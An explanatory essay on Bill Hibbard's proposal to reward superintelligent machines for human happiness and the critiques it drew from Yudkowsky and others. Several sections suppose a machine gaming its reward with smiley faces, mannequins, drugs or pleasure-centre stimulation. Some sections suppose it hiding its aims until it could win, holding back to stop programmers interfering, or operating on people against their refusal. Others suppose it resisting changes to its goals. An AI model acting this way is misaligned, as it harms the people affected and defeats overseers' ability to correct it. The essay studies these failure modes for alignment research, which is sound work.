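# Bill Hibbard's proposal to build superintelligent machines that value human happiness, and its later revision

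## How the happiness-valuing machine was meant to work

In February 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published a short magazine column on how to ensure the safety of superintelligence, meaning a machine mind far more capable than any human. He proposed that such machines learn their behaviour from human happiness. A behaviour would be strengthened if it made people happy and weakened if it made them unhappy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked the way the machine would recognise happiness and turned the proposal into a standard example of failure. Hibbard kept revising it until he withdrew it in 2012.

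Hibbard came to the subject from visualization, which turns large sets of data, such as weather records, into pictures. He recalled in *Open Source AI* (2008) that his program Vis5D was the first open-source system for doing this in three dimensions. His 2001 column in *Computer Graphics*, which normally covered visualization, condensed a book he was drafting. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and worried about their social reach. A person can know perhaps 200 others well, but a machine running on internet servers might know billions, and could then manipulate a society in ways its members would never understand.

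Hibbard's design combines two kinds of learning. Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from a signal that scores their results. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting and nothing for jumping up learns to sit more often. Hibbard called what the signal measures the reinforcement value, which is biscuits for the dog and human happiness for his machine. He also called it the machine's emotion, following neuroscientists who use that word for whatever rewards and punishes learning in a brain. Supervised learning is learning to sort new cases from examples that people have already labelled, as a child whose parent has named the animals in a picture book can later tell a cow from a horse in a field. Hibbard wanted supervised learning to produce the score and reinforcement learning to act on it. He did not commit to a particular algorithm for either. In *Reply to AIRisk*,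 Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning as only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means.

### The 2001 design

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) describes the whole mechanism in one paragraph. Engineers first build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, a sorting task that needs no general intelligence. They then hard-wire the trained recogniser into a far more intelligent machine, so that it is fixed before that machine starts to use it. The recogniser scores the intelligent machine's behaviour by how the people around it react. The machine repeats what it was doing if they look and sound happy, and does less of it if they look unhappy.

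A machine that reacted only to the faces in front of it would neglect people's future happiness, so Hibbard added prediction. Investors were already using learning machines to forecast securities prices, and he thought an intelligent machine could similarly learn to forecast human happiness, with its designers including the forecasts in the reinforcement value. He also suggested forecasts of health and wealth, but in later papers he preferred to use each person's own happiness as the measure.

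Hibbard set this against the best-known earlier idea, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics of 1942. Asimov's fictional robots may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders that do not conflict with that, and may protect themselves only when this conflicts with neither duty. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". His 2002 conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* argued that the laws would protect nobody if the machines judged their own cases, and that the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges. Hand-written rules had already failed to produce intelligence in the programs known as expert systems, and he saw no reason why they should do better at producing good conduct. Since a mind learns judgement, he reasoned, safety should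 be built into whatever steers the learning.

This is a fairly strong argument against fixed rules, but a reward for happiness still requires interpretation. Something has to decide what counts as happiness, just as a judge has to decide what counts as harm under a law. In the 2001 design, the simple recogniser makes that decision once, before the intelligent machine exists.

Hibbard saw that a crude reward could go wrong, and the column already contains several safeguards. The most important concerns averages. Suppose three people score −4, 6 and 7 on a scale from −10 to 10. Their average is 3. If the unhappy person dies, the average rises to 6.5, and a machine that maximises average happiness would learn to treat the death as a success. Hibbard therefore ruled out any single number of that kind and offered a mother's love as the model. A mother values each child and puts her energy where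 the need is greatest, though in 2001 Hibbard had not yet turned this comparison into a formula.

Hibbard also worried about a loving machine that would not leave people alone. His remedy was to reward it when people want its company, so that it would try to be attractive without forcing itself on anyone. It was also to have no values in its own interest, because people could never follow its thoughts well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs. In the 2002 paper, Hibbard relaxed this rule slightly. He accepted that a machine will come to value some things for itself, such as more accurate predictions, because they help it serve people, and he called such interests safe because they stay subordinate to human ones. This overlooks a problem, since a machine that predicts better with more computers has a reason to take computers that people need. In 2005 Hibbard addressed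 this case by adding a restriction that the machine may expand its computing only when its own model forecasts a net gain in human happiness.

### From smiles to long-term happiness

Hibbard uses the credit assignment problem, which is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later result, to explain why a machine that scores itself on smiles would care whether people's lives go well. Suppose a machine that runs a city's buses cancels an early service in March. By June, some riders have lost their jobs for arriving late and look miserable, but the machine has made thousands of other decisions in between. If it simply links each action to the next face it sees, it will never find the cause.

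Animal brains have a known mechanism for learning which acts lead to rewards when the delay between them is short and predictable. Hibbard argued that when the delay is long or unpredictable, a mind needs a simulation model of the world. An act and a reward that are months apart in reality can be moments apart in the simulation, so the short-delay mechanism can link them. A chess player does something like this when thinking through a line of play and learning from how it would have ended. Hibbard even proposed that consciousness evolved as this simulator.

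Hibbard concluded that a machine with a good enough model will trace happy faces back to whatever produces them. In a message of 30 May 2003 to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence, he listed family life, food and shelter, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation among the causes of happiness, and drug addiction and loneliness among the causes of unhappiness. In a message of 11 May 2003, he had compared this process to a baby's love for its mother, which begins with touch, warmth, milk and smiles. As the child's model of the world grows, those simple signals become connected to a rich set of values about her. He expected the same of "any truly intelligent AI".

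The first half of this argument is sound, since long delays do call for a model. The second half relies on the comparison with a baby. A world model gives a machine knowledge of every way to raise its score, including ways no parent would recognise as love. Children grow up with many drives besides the wish to see a smile, and Hibbard gave no separate argument that a machine with only that drive would develop as they do.

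The book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, came out in October 2002 under the same title as the column. Compared with Hibbard's April 2001 draft, *Götterdämmerung*, its chapter list has new entries on the state of the art in machine intelligence, "Brain Engineering", public policy for information technology, and existing connections between brains and machines. A summary on the SL4 mailing list that month picked out four main ideas, including the theory of consciousness as a simulator. James Rogers, a list member, rejected most of the four but thought it much smarter to steer a learning machine with human happiness than with copies of animal emotions. Hibbard replied that month, defending the ideas Rogers had rejected.

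The book's main addition on safety is a concern about who teaches the machines. People will have to teach the first intelligent machines most of what the machines know, including how to balance one person's happiness against another's, and a machine that values human happiness will want to please its teachers. Hibbard therefore wanted the teachers to be well-adjusted people, publicly monitored and screened the way governments screen those who control major weapons.

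### The changes of 2004 to 2008

In 2004 Hibbard gave up the fixed recogniser. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* argued that intelligent machines would speed up changes in the world, so a recogniser fixed at the start would go out of date. He proposed instead two sets of learning processes running side by side. The recognition processes learn who is human and who is happy, and are scored on agreement from the people they currently recognise as human. The behaviour processes learn how to act in the world, and are scored on human happiness as the recognition processes currently define it. Hibbard explained in a message of 7 June 2006 that he had in mind people who might take on other physical forms and still want the machine to count them as people.

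This design is circular because the recogniser learns from the agreement of people it already accepts as human. Anyone it leaves out at the start therefore has no say in correcting it. Hibbard thought this danger was small because humans agree so widely on what a human is.

The same paper turns the mother's love into rules. Unhappiness should probably weigh much more heavily than happiness. The dead may stay in the calculation at the lowest possible value. This fixes the problem in the example of the three people, because the death now changes the scores to −10, 6 and 7 and lowers the average from 3 to 1. The machine must also give heavy weight to the long term. Reinforcement learners usually do this with a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* days away is multiplied by γ^*t*. Take a drug that brings 10 units of happiness today and −3 on each of the next ten days.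 The total is about +7 if γ is 0.5, so the machine hands out the drug, but about −18 if γ is 0.99, so it doesn't.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, then changed the target from happiness at the moment to long-term life satisfaction. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's observation that people who chase pleasure tend not to find happiness. To combine many people's satisfaction, he borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people ignorant of their own place in society would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. The machine should likewise maximise the happiness of the least happy. Hibbard noticed that under this rule the machine might serve only a person whom nothing could console. His treatment of the dead makes this problem worse. If the dead count at the lowest possible value, then after the first death nothing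 the machine does can raise the minimum. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, went back to weighting unhappiness more heavily, which avoids the problem, whether or not he had it in mind.

In the 2008 paper, Hibbard also proposes that a machine should relearn its classifications from the general human consensus and value the life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He had suggested in 2001 that humans who move their minds into machine brains should have to accept hard-wired love for everyone. He now makes this a social contract in which any mind, human or machine, that wants much more than natural human intelligence must take on those values in exchange.

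### Regulation, and the quarrel of May 2003

In Hibbard's view, this design would not matter if the people who build the largest machines chose other values for them. Corporations would reward their machines for profit, and governments would reward theirs for political and military power. The "central thesis" of the 2005 essay is therefore that the public needs to learn about machine intelligence and form a broad movement for regulating its design. In 2001 he had already compared such rules to the safety regulations on cars and household chemicals. He wanted something between no regulation and the ban that the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for. He thought people would never accept a ban, given the promise of wealth without work.

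This put him at odds with the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's programme there was Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. The institute's main document expected any rules that Congress adopted to be unworkable, and trusted instead that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. On 9 May 2003 Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* called this a fundamental error. History, he wrote, teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals. He also objected that the guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definition, and that they defined friendliness in a way only a finished superintelligence could work out. Both gaps, he thought, would let a wealthy organisation fill in whatever values suited it. (He had a technical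 complaint as well, that the institute's model of intelligence rested on Bayesian reasoning, the updating of beliefs by the rules of probability, and neglected learning.)

Yudkowsky replied on 10 May 2003 that the danger came from people who would destroy the world by accident, since few want to do it on purpose. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could easily choose a fair set, and that the hard part was getting any chosen values into the machine at all. He listed six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's politics and rejected all of them, including the idea that government workers could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it. He said that even his own guidelines could not make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them.

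Hibbard answered that government workers already regulate nuclear plants, and that some government workers, like those on the Manhattan Project, are very able. In a message of 26 May 2003, he put the burden of proof on the designers, who would have to satisfy the inspectors. The nuclear comparison is weaker than he supposed, because reactor inspectors can draw on a settled theory of how reactors fail, and nobody in 2003 had such a theory for minds. His argument about timing was stronger. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, had suggested that the real disagreement was over speed. Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late if machines went from first intelligence to superintelligence almost at once, but he expected the transition to take years or decades.

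The same day, Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said none of them had managed it so far. Hibbard replied three days later, on 29 May 2003, with a draft rule covering any artifact that learns and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. He guessed that *N* should be 10^15, which was 25 times the capacity of the supercomputer he had used as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear. The draft requires every such artifact to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, and to learn to recognise happiness through supervised training on faces, voices and body language, with experts in human behaviour as the trainers.

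Hibbard described a strict and a milder way to regulate superintelligent machines, though he admitted he had no experience of law enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project may build the machines, and powerful chips contain a circuit that shuts the chips down if someone links too many of them without an inspection certificate. In the milder version, private projects may get a licence, with inspectors embedded in their design teams.

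This answered only half of the challenge. An inspector can count operations per second, but checking the clause about happiness requires judging what a design's reward will lead it to do, which Yudkowsky had said government workers could not do. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. On 29 May 2003 he wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and added that if he supported regulation, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture. Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would bring safety by eliminating intelligence. Five years later, Hibbard still could not see who other than governments would enforce the strict constraints that the institute itself thought necessary.

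The politics of the draft also depended on the engineering, because the law would have required every large learning machine to use one particular reward, even if that reward was mistaken. In a message on 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard seemed to find the theory of Friendly AI relatively easy and the politics the main issue. Hibbard had denied in 2003 ever calling the theory easy, and his record supports him, because within about a year of drafting the rule he had decided that a recogniser fixed by supervised learning was not the safest choice.

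## Would the machine learn happiness or only its outward signs?

Hibbard's draft regulation drew the objection that later made his proposal famous. On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky picked out the clause about learning happiness from faces, voices and body language. He argued that a machine could satisfy it with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", or with a drug. A mannequin with the right face, voice and posture would trigger the recogniser just as a contented person does, and is easier to mass-produce. He added that nobody would see this coming, because the machine would keep pleasing real people until it had the means to replace them and calculated that it would not lose the fight.

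Hibbard answered the next day that this described a crude reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But a husband cares about his wife as well as the sound, while Hibbard's machine would have only the sound and the face. Hibbard also noted, correctly, that the argument counts against any value "grounded" in something a machine can observe, but this makes the difficulty more general without removing it.

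In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used smiley faces in place of the mannequins. It was written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and published in 2008. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and he explained to Hibbard that most AI researchers with similar ideas had voiced them only in conversation or email, while Hibbard had published his in a journal. In the chapter, Yudkowsky asks whether a network trained on smiling and frowning people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence with that network as its hard-wired reward might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He called this a technical failure, meaning that the code runs as written but does not do what its programmers think it does.

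### The tank story

Yudkowsky supported the smiley scenario with a story about the US Army, which he told most fully in his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. In the story, the Army wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, where it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

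The tank story is almost certainly untrue. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected retellings going back to 1992 and found no first-hand report behind any of them. The retellings differ on whose tanks these were, and on whether the network had picked up on cloud, shadow or the way the film was developed. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did carry out a real project at the company Philco-Ford in 1962–63. Kanal recalled that their network recognised tanks in aerial photographs well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The legend probably grew out of a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He told Yudkowsky in 2013 that, at the end of a talk in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, he had suggested that the speaker's network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. Gwern thinks that people gradually turned the suggestion into a finding as they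 repeated it.

In a footnote to the chapter, Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal but called failures of this type a major concern in practice. They do occur, though usually in a milder form. Gwern cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs scored 57% there and 36% on another collection. Despite the large drop, the program had still learned something about cars.

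However, Torralba and Efros tested their programs on photographs that other people had taken for other reasons. Hibbard's machine would shape its recogniser's input and favour whatever scored highest, so maximising the score could lead it to mistakes that ordinary photographs would reveal only by chance. Even a recogniser with a low error rate on ordinary faces might therefore do badly as a reward.

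### Telling apart and classifying

On 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed the Army's kind of network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than human eyes. In his public reply, he said the scenario was contradictory because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. On 7 June he asked Yudkowsky to choose between two claims: that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or that it can produce intelligence but must fail at friendliness.

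Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he was discussing a failure of friendliness, and he accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. Any computer can discriminate between the two images, since they are different strings of ones and zeros. Classifying them also requires deciding which images count as the same kind, and Yudkowsky argued that the pictures alone do not contain that decision. Someone could have trained a network on the same tank photographs to detect the weather, and would have been just as disappointed if it had learned to find tanks.

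He illustrated this with two small datasets. The first holds 15 labelled examples: three smiles marked "plus", and six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car marked "minus". After training on these, the machine grows into a superintelligence and meets the second set, 18 unlabelled items, some of kinds it has never seen. At least two rules fit all 15 labels. One counts only smiling people as "plus", and the other counts anything shaped like a smile.

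| Items | Only smiling people count | Any smile shape counts |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 smiles | plus | plus |
| Training: 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | minus | minus |
| New: 2 smiles | plus | plus |
| New: 3 smiley faces | **minus** | **plus** |
| New: 13 dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | minus | minus |

The rules agree on everything except the three smiley faces, and no test on the training examples could have shown which rule the machine had learned. Many other rules also fit, because the 15 labels logically leave all 18 new items open. Those items can be sorted in 2^18, or 262,144, ways without contradicting the training. For black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, Yudkowsky put the number of possible classification rules at 2^(2^65,536). The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, determines which one it learns. More computing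 power does not by itself make that bias match ours, and Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed on the tanks in the same way.

The huge number applies equally to cats, yet children learn what a cat is from a handful of examples because their bias suits the task. The example therefore shows that a machine could learn the wrong rule, but not that it probably would. Hibbard also had an obvious remedy, since trainers can show the machine smiley faces labeled "minus", and he pointed out that even simple networks can learn this difference. That removes one bad rule, but a very realistic miniature sculpture of a face might still pass, and trainers cannot label things that nobody has thought of yet.

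Yudkowsky's other argument was about timing. At first the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has reason to tell it that they don't count. It gets its smiles by pleasing people, and both rules in the table lead to the same good behaviour. Once it can make the faces, people will frown at the result, but an enormous number of tiny smiles will outweigh their frowns. Yudkowsky wrote on 6 June that "The AI *is* the code", so it would not inspect its own reward and reject it as faulty.

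How far this holds depends on how suddenly the machine becomes powerful. Hibbard expected the transition to take years or decades, which would leave time for small warnings, such as a machine that starts covering walls with posters of smiling faces. But a commenter under *Magical Categories* pointed out that a machine that understood its situation might hold back. A few smiles from its programmers would be worth very little to it compared with those it could produce later, so its main reason to behave well early would be to keep the programmers from interfering. A slow transition therefore helps only if the warnings come before the machine can hide them.

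### Human agreement as the teacher

Hibbard gave his best reply on 15 June. People constantly rely on shared classifications, and Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will match this consensus if it learns classifications by being rewarded for agreeing with humans. This is the two-process design of 2004, and it does solve the problem shown in the table, because people asked about the three smiley faces will say "minus". He also said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

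Yudkowsky had already criticised this design in his message of 12 June. A machine that learns what happiness is from signs of human agreement needs some way to recognise agreement. He imagined tiny molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" and asked what would make the machine class them as a bad example of agreement and a real person saying the same words as a good one. Hibbard quoted the passage but answered only that he had never endorsed neural networks as the route to intelligence.

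Hibbard could have added that if the machine starts by consulting the right people, they will refuse to admit the speakers. The speakers would then be admitted only if the machine built them before it asked, or if its idea of a human was already broad enough to include them. So the counterexample does not prove that the design must fail, but it does widen the circularity in it. Hibbard treated recognizing agreement as easy because people find it easy, yet the machine also needs a sound idea of what counts as agreement before people can correct its idea of happiness.

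People may find it easy to generalise as other people do because they have similar brains. Gwern quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who retold the tank story in 1992 and concluded that a network must share the human brain's size, architecture and socialization, among other things, before it generalises as people do. That requirement was too strict, since current language models are built very differently from brains and still sort most everyday cases much as people would. Hibbard was largely right that a machine can learn the human consensus.

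### Knowing, rewarding and acting

Much of the dispute came from conflating three questions: whether the machine knows what people mean by happiness, whether its reward encodes that meaning, and whether the trained machine acts on what the reward encodes. Hibbard's charge of contradiction concerns the first. A machine that can run a galaxy surely knows that a smiley face is not a happy person, but that knowledge is in its model of the world. In the 2001 design, the reward comes from a separate recogniser that is already fixed, so the machine could understand happiness and still be rewarded for smiles.

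Neither man paid much attention to whether the machine would act on its reward, and it may not, even when the reward is right. In *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a dog owner described sitting on the floor to teach the dog to roll over. When the owner later gave the command from a chair, the dog shuffled to the right, hit a wall and fell over. The owner had rewarded the correct trick throughout, but the dog had learned to point its head at its owner and keep moving right until it flipped, which produced a roll when the owner was on the floor.

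*Magical Categories* is mostly about the reward. Yudkowsky accused Hibbard of treating "smile" as a simple category when its boundary depends on what the speaker wants. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though the picture is only paint. Hibbard would exclude molecular smiley faces because he doesn't want his machine to make them, but the photographs don't show that reason. New technology also creates cases that old examples cannot settle. Yudkowsky mentioned Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine what to do about her, because nobody then was on life support.

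Even a perfect definition of a human smile would not be enough. Yudkowsky wrote that a machine with exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile would eventually take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. This failure differs from the smiley faces because the recogniser identifies smiles correctly, but a smile is only evidence of happiness. Hibbard's world model was supposed to solve this by tracing smiles back to good lives, but as long as the machine is rewarded for smiles, a good life is only one way to produce them.

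Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, took a middle position in the comments. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad idea because the goal was too shallow. But he thought intelligence requires reliable deep abstractions. A superintelligence might therefore fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused them with happy people. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the deep one, since an apple is at once a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He added that Legg's point weakened Hibbard's position, because a machine that is rewarded for smiling faces and never confuses them with happiness will go on pursuing the faces. This argument is correct if the machine is rewarded for faces, and it answers the charge of contradiction. Hibbard's remaining defence was that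 a good recogniser would reward happiness and not faces.

In a later comment on the same essay, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, granted that it may make no sense to imagine a superintelligence too dumb to understand human values. But an earlier machine, he argued, might be clever enough to design better machines before it could understand those values, and its goals would shape everything that came after. Another reader objected that Bensinger was assuming a reward sealed off from the machine's growing understanding, and that a moral sense left free to develop would improve with everything else. A third replied that a machine free to redefine "happy" could most easily define it as a counter that always goes up. Hibbard had proposed both arrangements, with a sealed-off recogniser in 2001 and one that kept learning in 2004.

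### Later defenders and critics

Richard Loosemore strongly supported Hibbard in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), calling the smiley scenario logically incoherent. Loosemore argued that an intelligent machine knows its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers protest that it has misunderstood happiness, it should take this as a sign of error, and a machine that replies "I don't care" must be treating its conclusions as infallible. He thought such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. A safer mind, in his view, would balance many weak constraints at once, as human minds do, so that no single badly written goal could control its behavior.

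Loosemore also discussed a proposal for checking code, a part of the program that compares the machine's goal with what its programmers say they intended. In 2011 Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. The question is fair, because the order of steps matters, but the designers still have to write the rule about consulting first so that the machine cannot satisfy it in some unintended way.

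The argument from fallibility is weaker. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, the machine believes its programmers' protest and understands that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody built it to pursue what they want. Doubt about its own reasoning would make such a machine recheck whether its plan produces the most smiles, but the programmers' disappointment is no evidence about that. Their protest could change its behaviour only if its goal already gave weight to what they intended. Loosemore's checking code was meant to provide this, and Hibbard's 2001 design lacked it.

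Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, partly agreed with Loosemore, writing that many of the standard thought experiments are misleading because they depict something highly unrealistic. He defended them as a quick answer to people who assume that morality just means making people happy and that happiness is simple. The smiley faces seem reasonable for that purpose, though as an illustration rather than a forecast.

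In 2022 LessWrong readers were still arguing over whether Yudkowsky had misrepresented Hibbard. One complained that Hibbard had proposed learning happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that Yudkowsky had reduced this to a machine that values smiles. The complaint is fair about the wording. It also matters a little to the argument, because each extra kind of evidence excludes some of the bad rules the machine might learn. A flat smiley face has no voice or posture, so it was a weaker example than the mannequins of 2003.

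Another participant answered that Yudkowsky's point had always been that the machine would know what people value and not care. The 2008 essay doesn't quite support this. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of a word like "good" to the machine when no set of training examples can fully mark them out. Claims like this about how hard it is to teach a category can go out of date. In the same essay he mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the results of its own games, using a neural network together with a search through possible moves. Chess is an easier case, though, because the rules determine the result of every game, and nothing comparable determines whether a person is happy.

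The success of language models helps Hibbard more than chess does. When asked whether a molecular smiley face is a happy person, a current model answers no. Bensinger worried that machines would gain this kind of understanding only after they had become too powerful to correct, but they gained it while people could still retrain them. Hibbard's plan to train the recogniser first therefore looks more workable than it did in 2008. However, the models' good answers do not establish that a recogniser would stay accurate once a far more capable machine was searching for whatever scores highest on it.

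## What goes wrong even if happiness is recognised correctly

Suppose Hibbard's recogniser identifies human happiness without error and gives no credit for smiley faces or mannequins. The machine can still raise its score either by improving people's lives or by changing people so that they are happy whatever their lives are like. Nothing in the 2001 design favours improving their lives unless that happens to be easier.

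### Drugs and pleasure centres

In May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that both the mannequins and "euphoride", an imaginary drug that produces bliss, would satisfy Hibbard's draft regulation. The drug is a harder case than the mannequins because a drugged person is real and really does feel wonderful, so a better recogniser would not help.

Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine's model of the world would predict that drug addiction causes unhappiness. That is true of the drugs people take now, which ruin their health, finances and families. But a superintelligence could presumably design a drug without these effects, and its model would then correctly predict lasting happiness.

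The objection returned in June 2006, after Hibbard complained that his critics kept attacking a weak version of his idea. He asked Yudkowsky to assume a machine that meets six conditions:

1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning how to do so as humans evolve.
2. It counts the dead at the lowest possible happiness.
3. It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason to change the number of people.
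4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on helping unhappy people.
5. It models every person and what produces long-term happiness in each of them.
6. It models how people's interactions affect the happiness of each.

Hibbard argued that if a weaker machine failed, this would show only that the critic's objection depended on a weaker machine. His request was reasonable, but Yudkowsky dismissed the list of conditions as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and irrelevant to his point about classification. Yudkowsky did suggest that the first condition should require the machine to classify as humans do, and Hibbard agreed that this wording was better.

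Robin Lee Powell, another participant on SL4, had answered Hibbard's challenge the day he issued it, describing a machine that finds the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaves them switched on. This seems to meet all six conditions. The machine can identify humans, nobody dies, and the number of people stays the same. It can treat the most miserable people first, and its models correctly predict that the pleasure will last. Only the word "happiness" in the fifth condition might rule the plan out, depending on what it means.

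Hibbard tried to define happiness in a way that ruled out keeping people's pleasure centres permanently on. Psychologists distinguish hedonic well-being, which is pleasure, from eudaimonic well-being, which is living a full and meaningful life. Since 2005 Hibbard had wanted the machine to go by long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell replied that leaving the pleasure centres on would be long-term life satisfaction, and that the machine could otherwise switch on the "satisfaction centers". Hibbard answered that most people would not see life satisfaction in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on. He said they would look for an active life with love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation, and that a machine that had learned to classify happiness as people do would look for the same things.

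Hibbard had also asked why, if Powell could see that people would not want something done to them, a machine that understood people as well as he did would do it anyway. Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want", whereas the machine cares only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account.

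That answer treats a refusal as evidence about happiness, and other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose a woman's happiness, on a scale from −10 to 10, would be 6 in each of the next 50 years if the machine left her alone, for a total of 300. The machine proposes to operate on her brain, she refuses, and it operates anyway. She is furious for a year, scoring −10, and then contented for the other 49, scoring 9 in each, for a total of 431. Even if unhappiness counts ten times as much as happiness, the total is 341. Hibbard gave the long term heavy weight to stop the machine from pandering to immediate pleasure, but here the same weighting favours the operation.

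His definition excludes people who lie in bed in a state of bliss, but not a woman who still has her job, friends and curiosity after the operation and is now much more easily satisfied with them. Most observers would say she was living well.

Powell's last objection was that he had a rich moral system while the machine had only a single reward, and that no patch could make that reward sufficient. Hibbard thought that wanting everyone to be happy probably amounted to sympathy and liking, and that a moral system would grow out of these as the machine dealt with people. He was open to adding other motives, though in 2005 he had called it very dangerous to give machines social emotions such as anger and jealousy. Sympathy alone does not supply the moral system Powell was asking for. A doctor with great sympathy for a patient may be more tempted to override the patient's refusal, and usually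 holds back because of a separate belief that the decision belongs to the patient.

### A machine that can rewrite itself

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already argued about happiness and wants in December 2002, in an exchange about self-modification. Yudkowsky claimed that a simple goal system based on reward and punishment would "almost instantly short out" once it could change its own code. Suppose praise has trained a machine to build parks. If people later tire of parks, the part of the machine that learns from praise will train it to build something else. But the machine judges every plan by its current goal, and leaving that part in place would mean fewer parks. So the machine deletes the part, and its goal can no longer change with what people want, which is why Yudkowsky said such a system "flash-freezes itself".

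Hibbard first suggested that Yudkowsky had left out the simulation model that lets a learner predict long-term results. Yudkowsky said that he had included one and could not see what difference it made. In his next reply, on 13 December, Hibbard treated the lock as an advantage. The machine would predict how each change to itself would affect its values and refuse any change that harmed them, so its development would stay "locked into serving human happiness". He pointed out that Goertzel had the opposite worry, that the machine's values would drift. Hibbard thought they could drift safely, because a machine that values people's happiness takes on whatever people come to value.

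In Yudkowsky's flash-freeze argument, the machine judges plans by what it has learned to pursue, such as parks, while Hibbard's machine judges them by the human happiness it expects them to produce. Hibbard's machine needs to keep learning what makes people happy, so it has a good reason to keep the part of itself that learns. His reply therefore answers the argument as long as the machine judges plans by human happiness. As evidence that it would go on doing so, he offered only the comparison that no sane mother would change her brain so that she stopped loving her children. He attempted a proof of this only in the design that replaced this one.

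Yudkowsky also asked how the design would recover if happiness turned out to be the wrong goal. His own best guess, which he said might be wrong, was that good consists of people getting what they want, however they define it. Hibbard answered, "Getting what I want makes me happy." That is often true, but people can also be happy without getting what they want. A father who wants his daughter to be safe will be happy if he believes she is, so a machine rewarded for his happiness can produce that belief without protecting her.

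Hibbard called recovery from the programmers' philosophical errors a major issue for any design. He then discussed the danger that a machine built to value everyone's happiness might malfunction, and advised approaching the most powerful machines slowly and carefully. But Yudkowsky had asked about a machine that works as designed and has the wrong goal. Such a machine's resistance to changing its goal would do harm, because it would oppose people who tried to give it a better one if it expected the change to make them less happy.

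Yudkowsky had no working alternative either. He wanted a machine to treat its goals as possibly mistaken claims about something outside itself, somewhat as people treat moral beliefs. For the details, he referred Hibbard to *Creating Friendly AI*, his institute's main document. By June 2006 he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct.

The weakest part of Hibbard's answer is the idea that people would control the drift. In the same message, he warned that a machine able to know billions of people intimately could dominate any public debate. Such a machine could influence what people value, and it would have reason to, because some values are much easier to satisfy than others.

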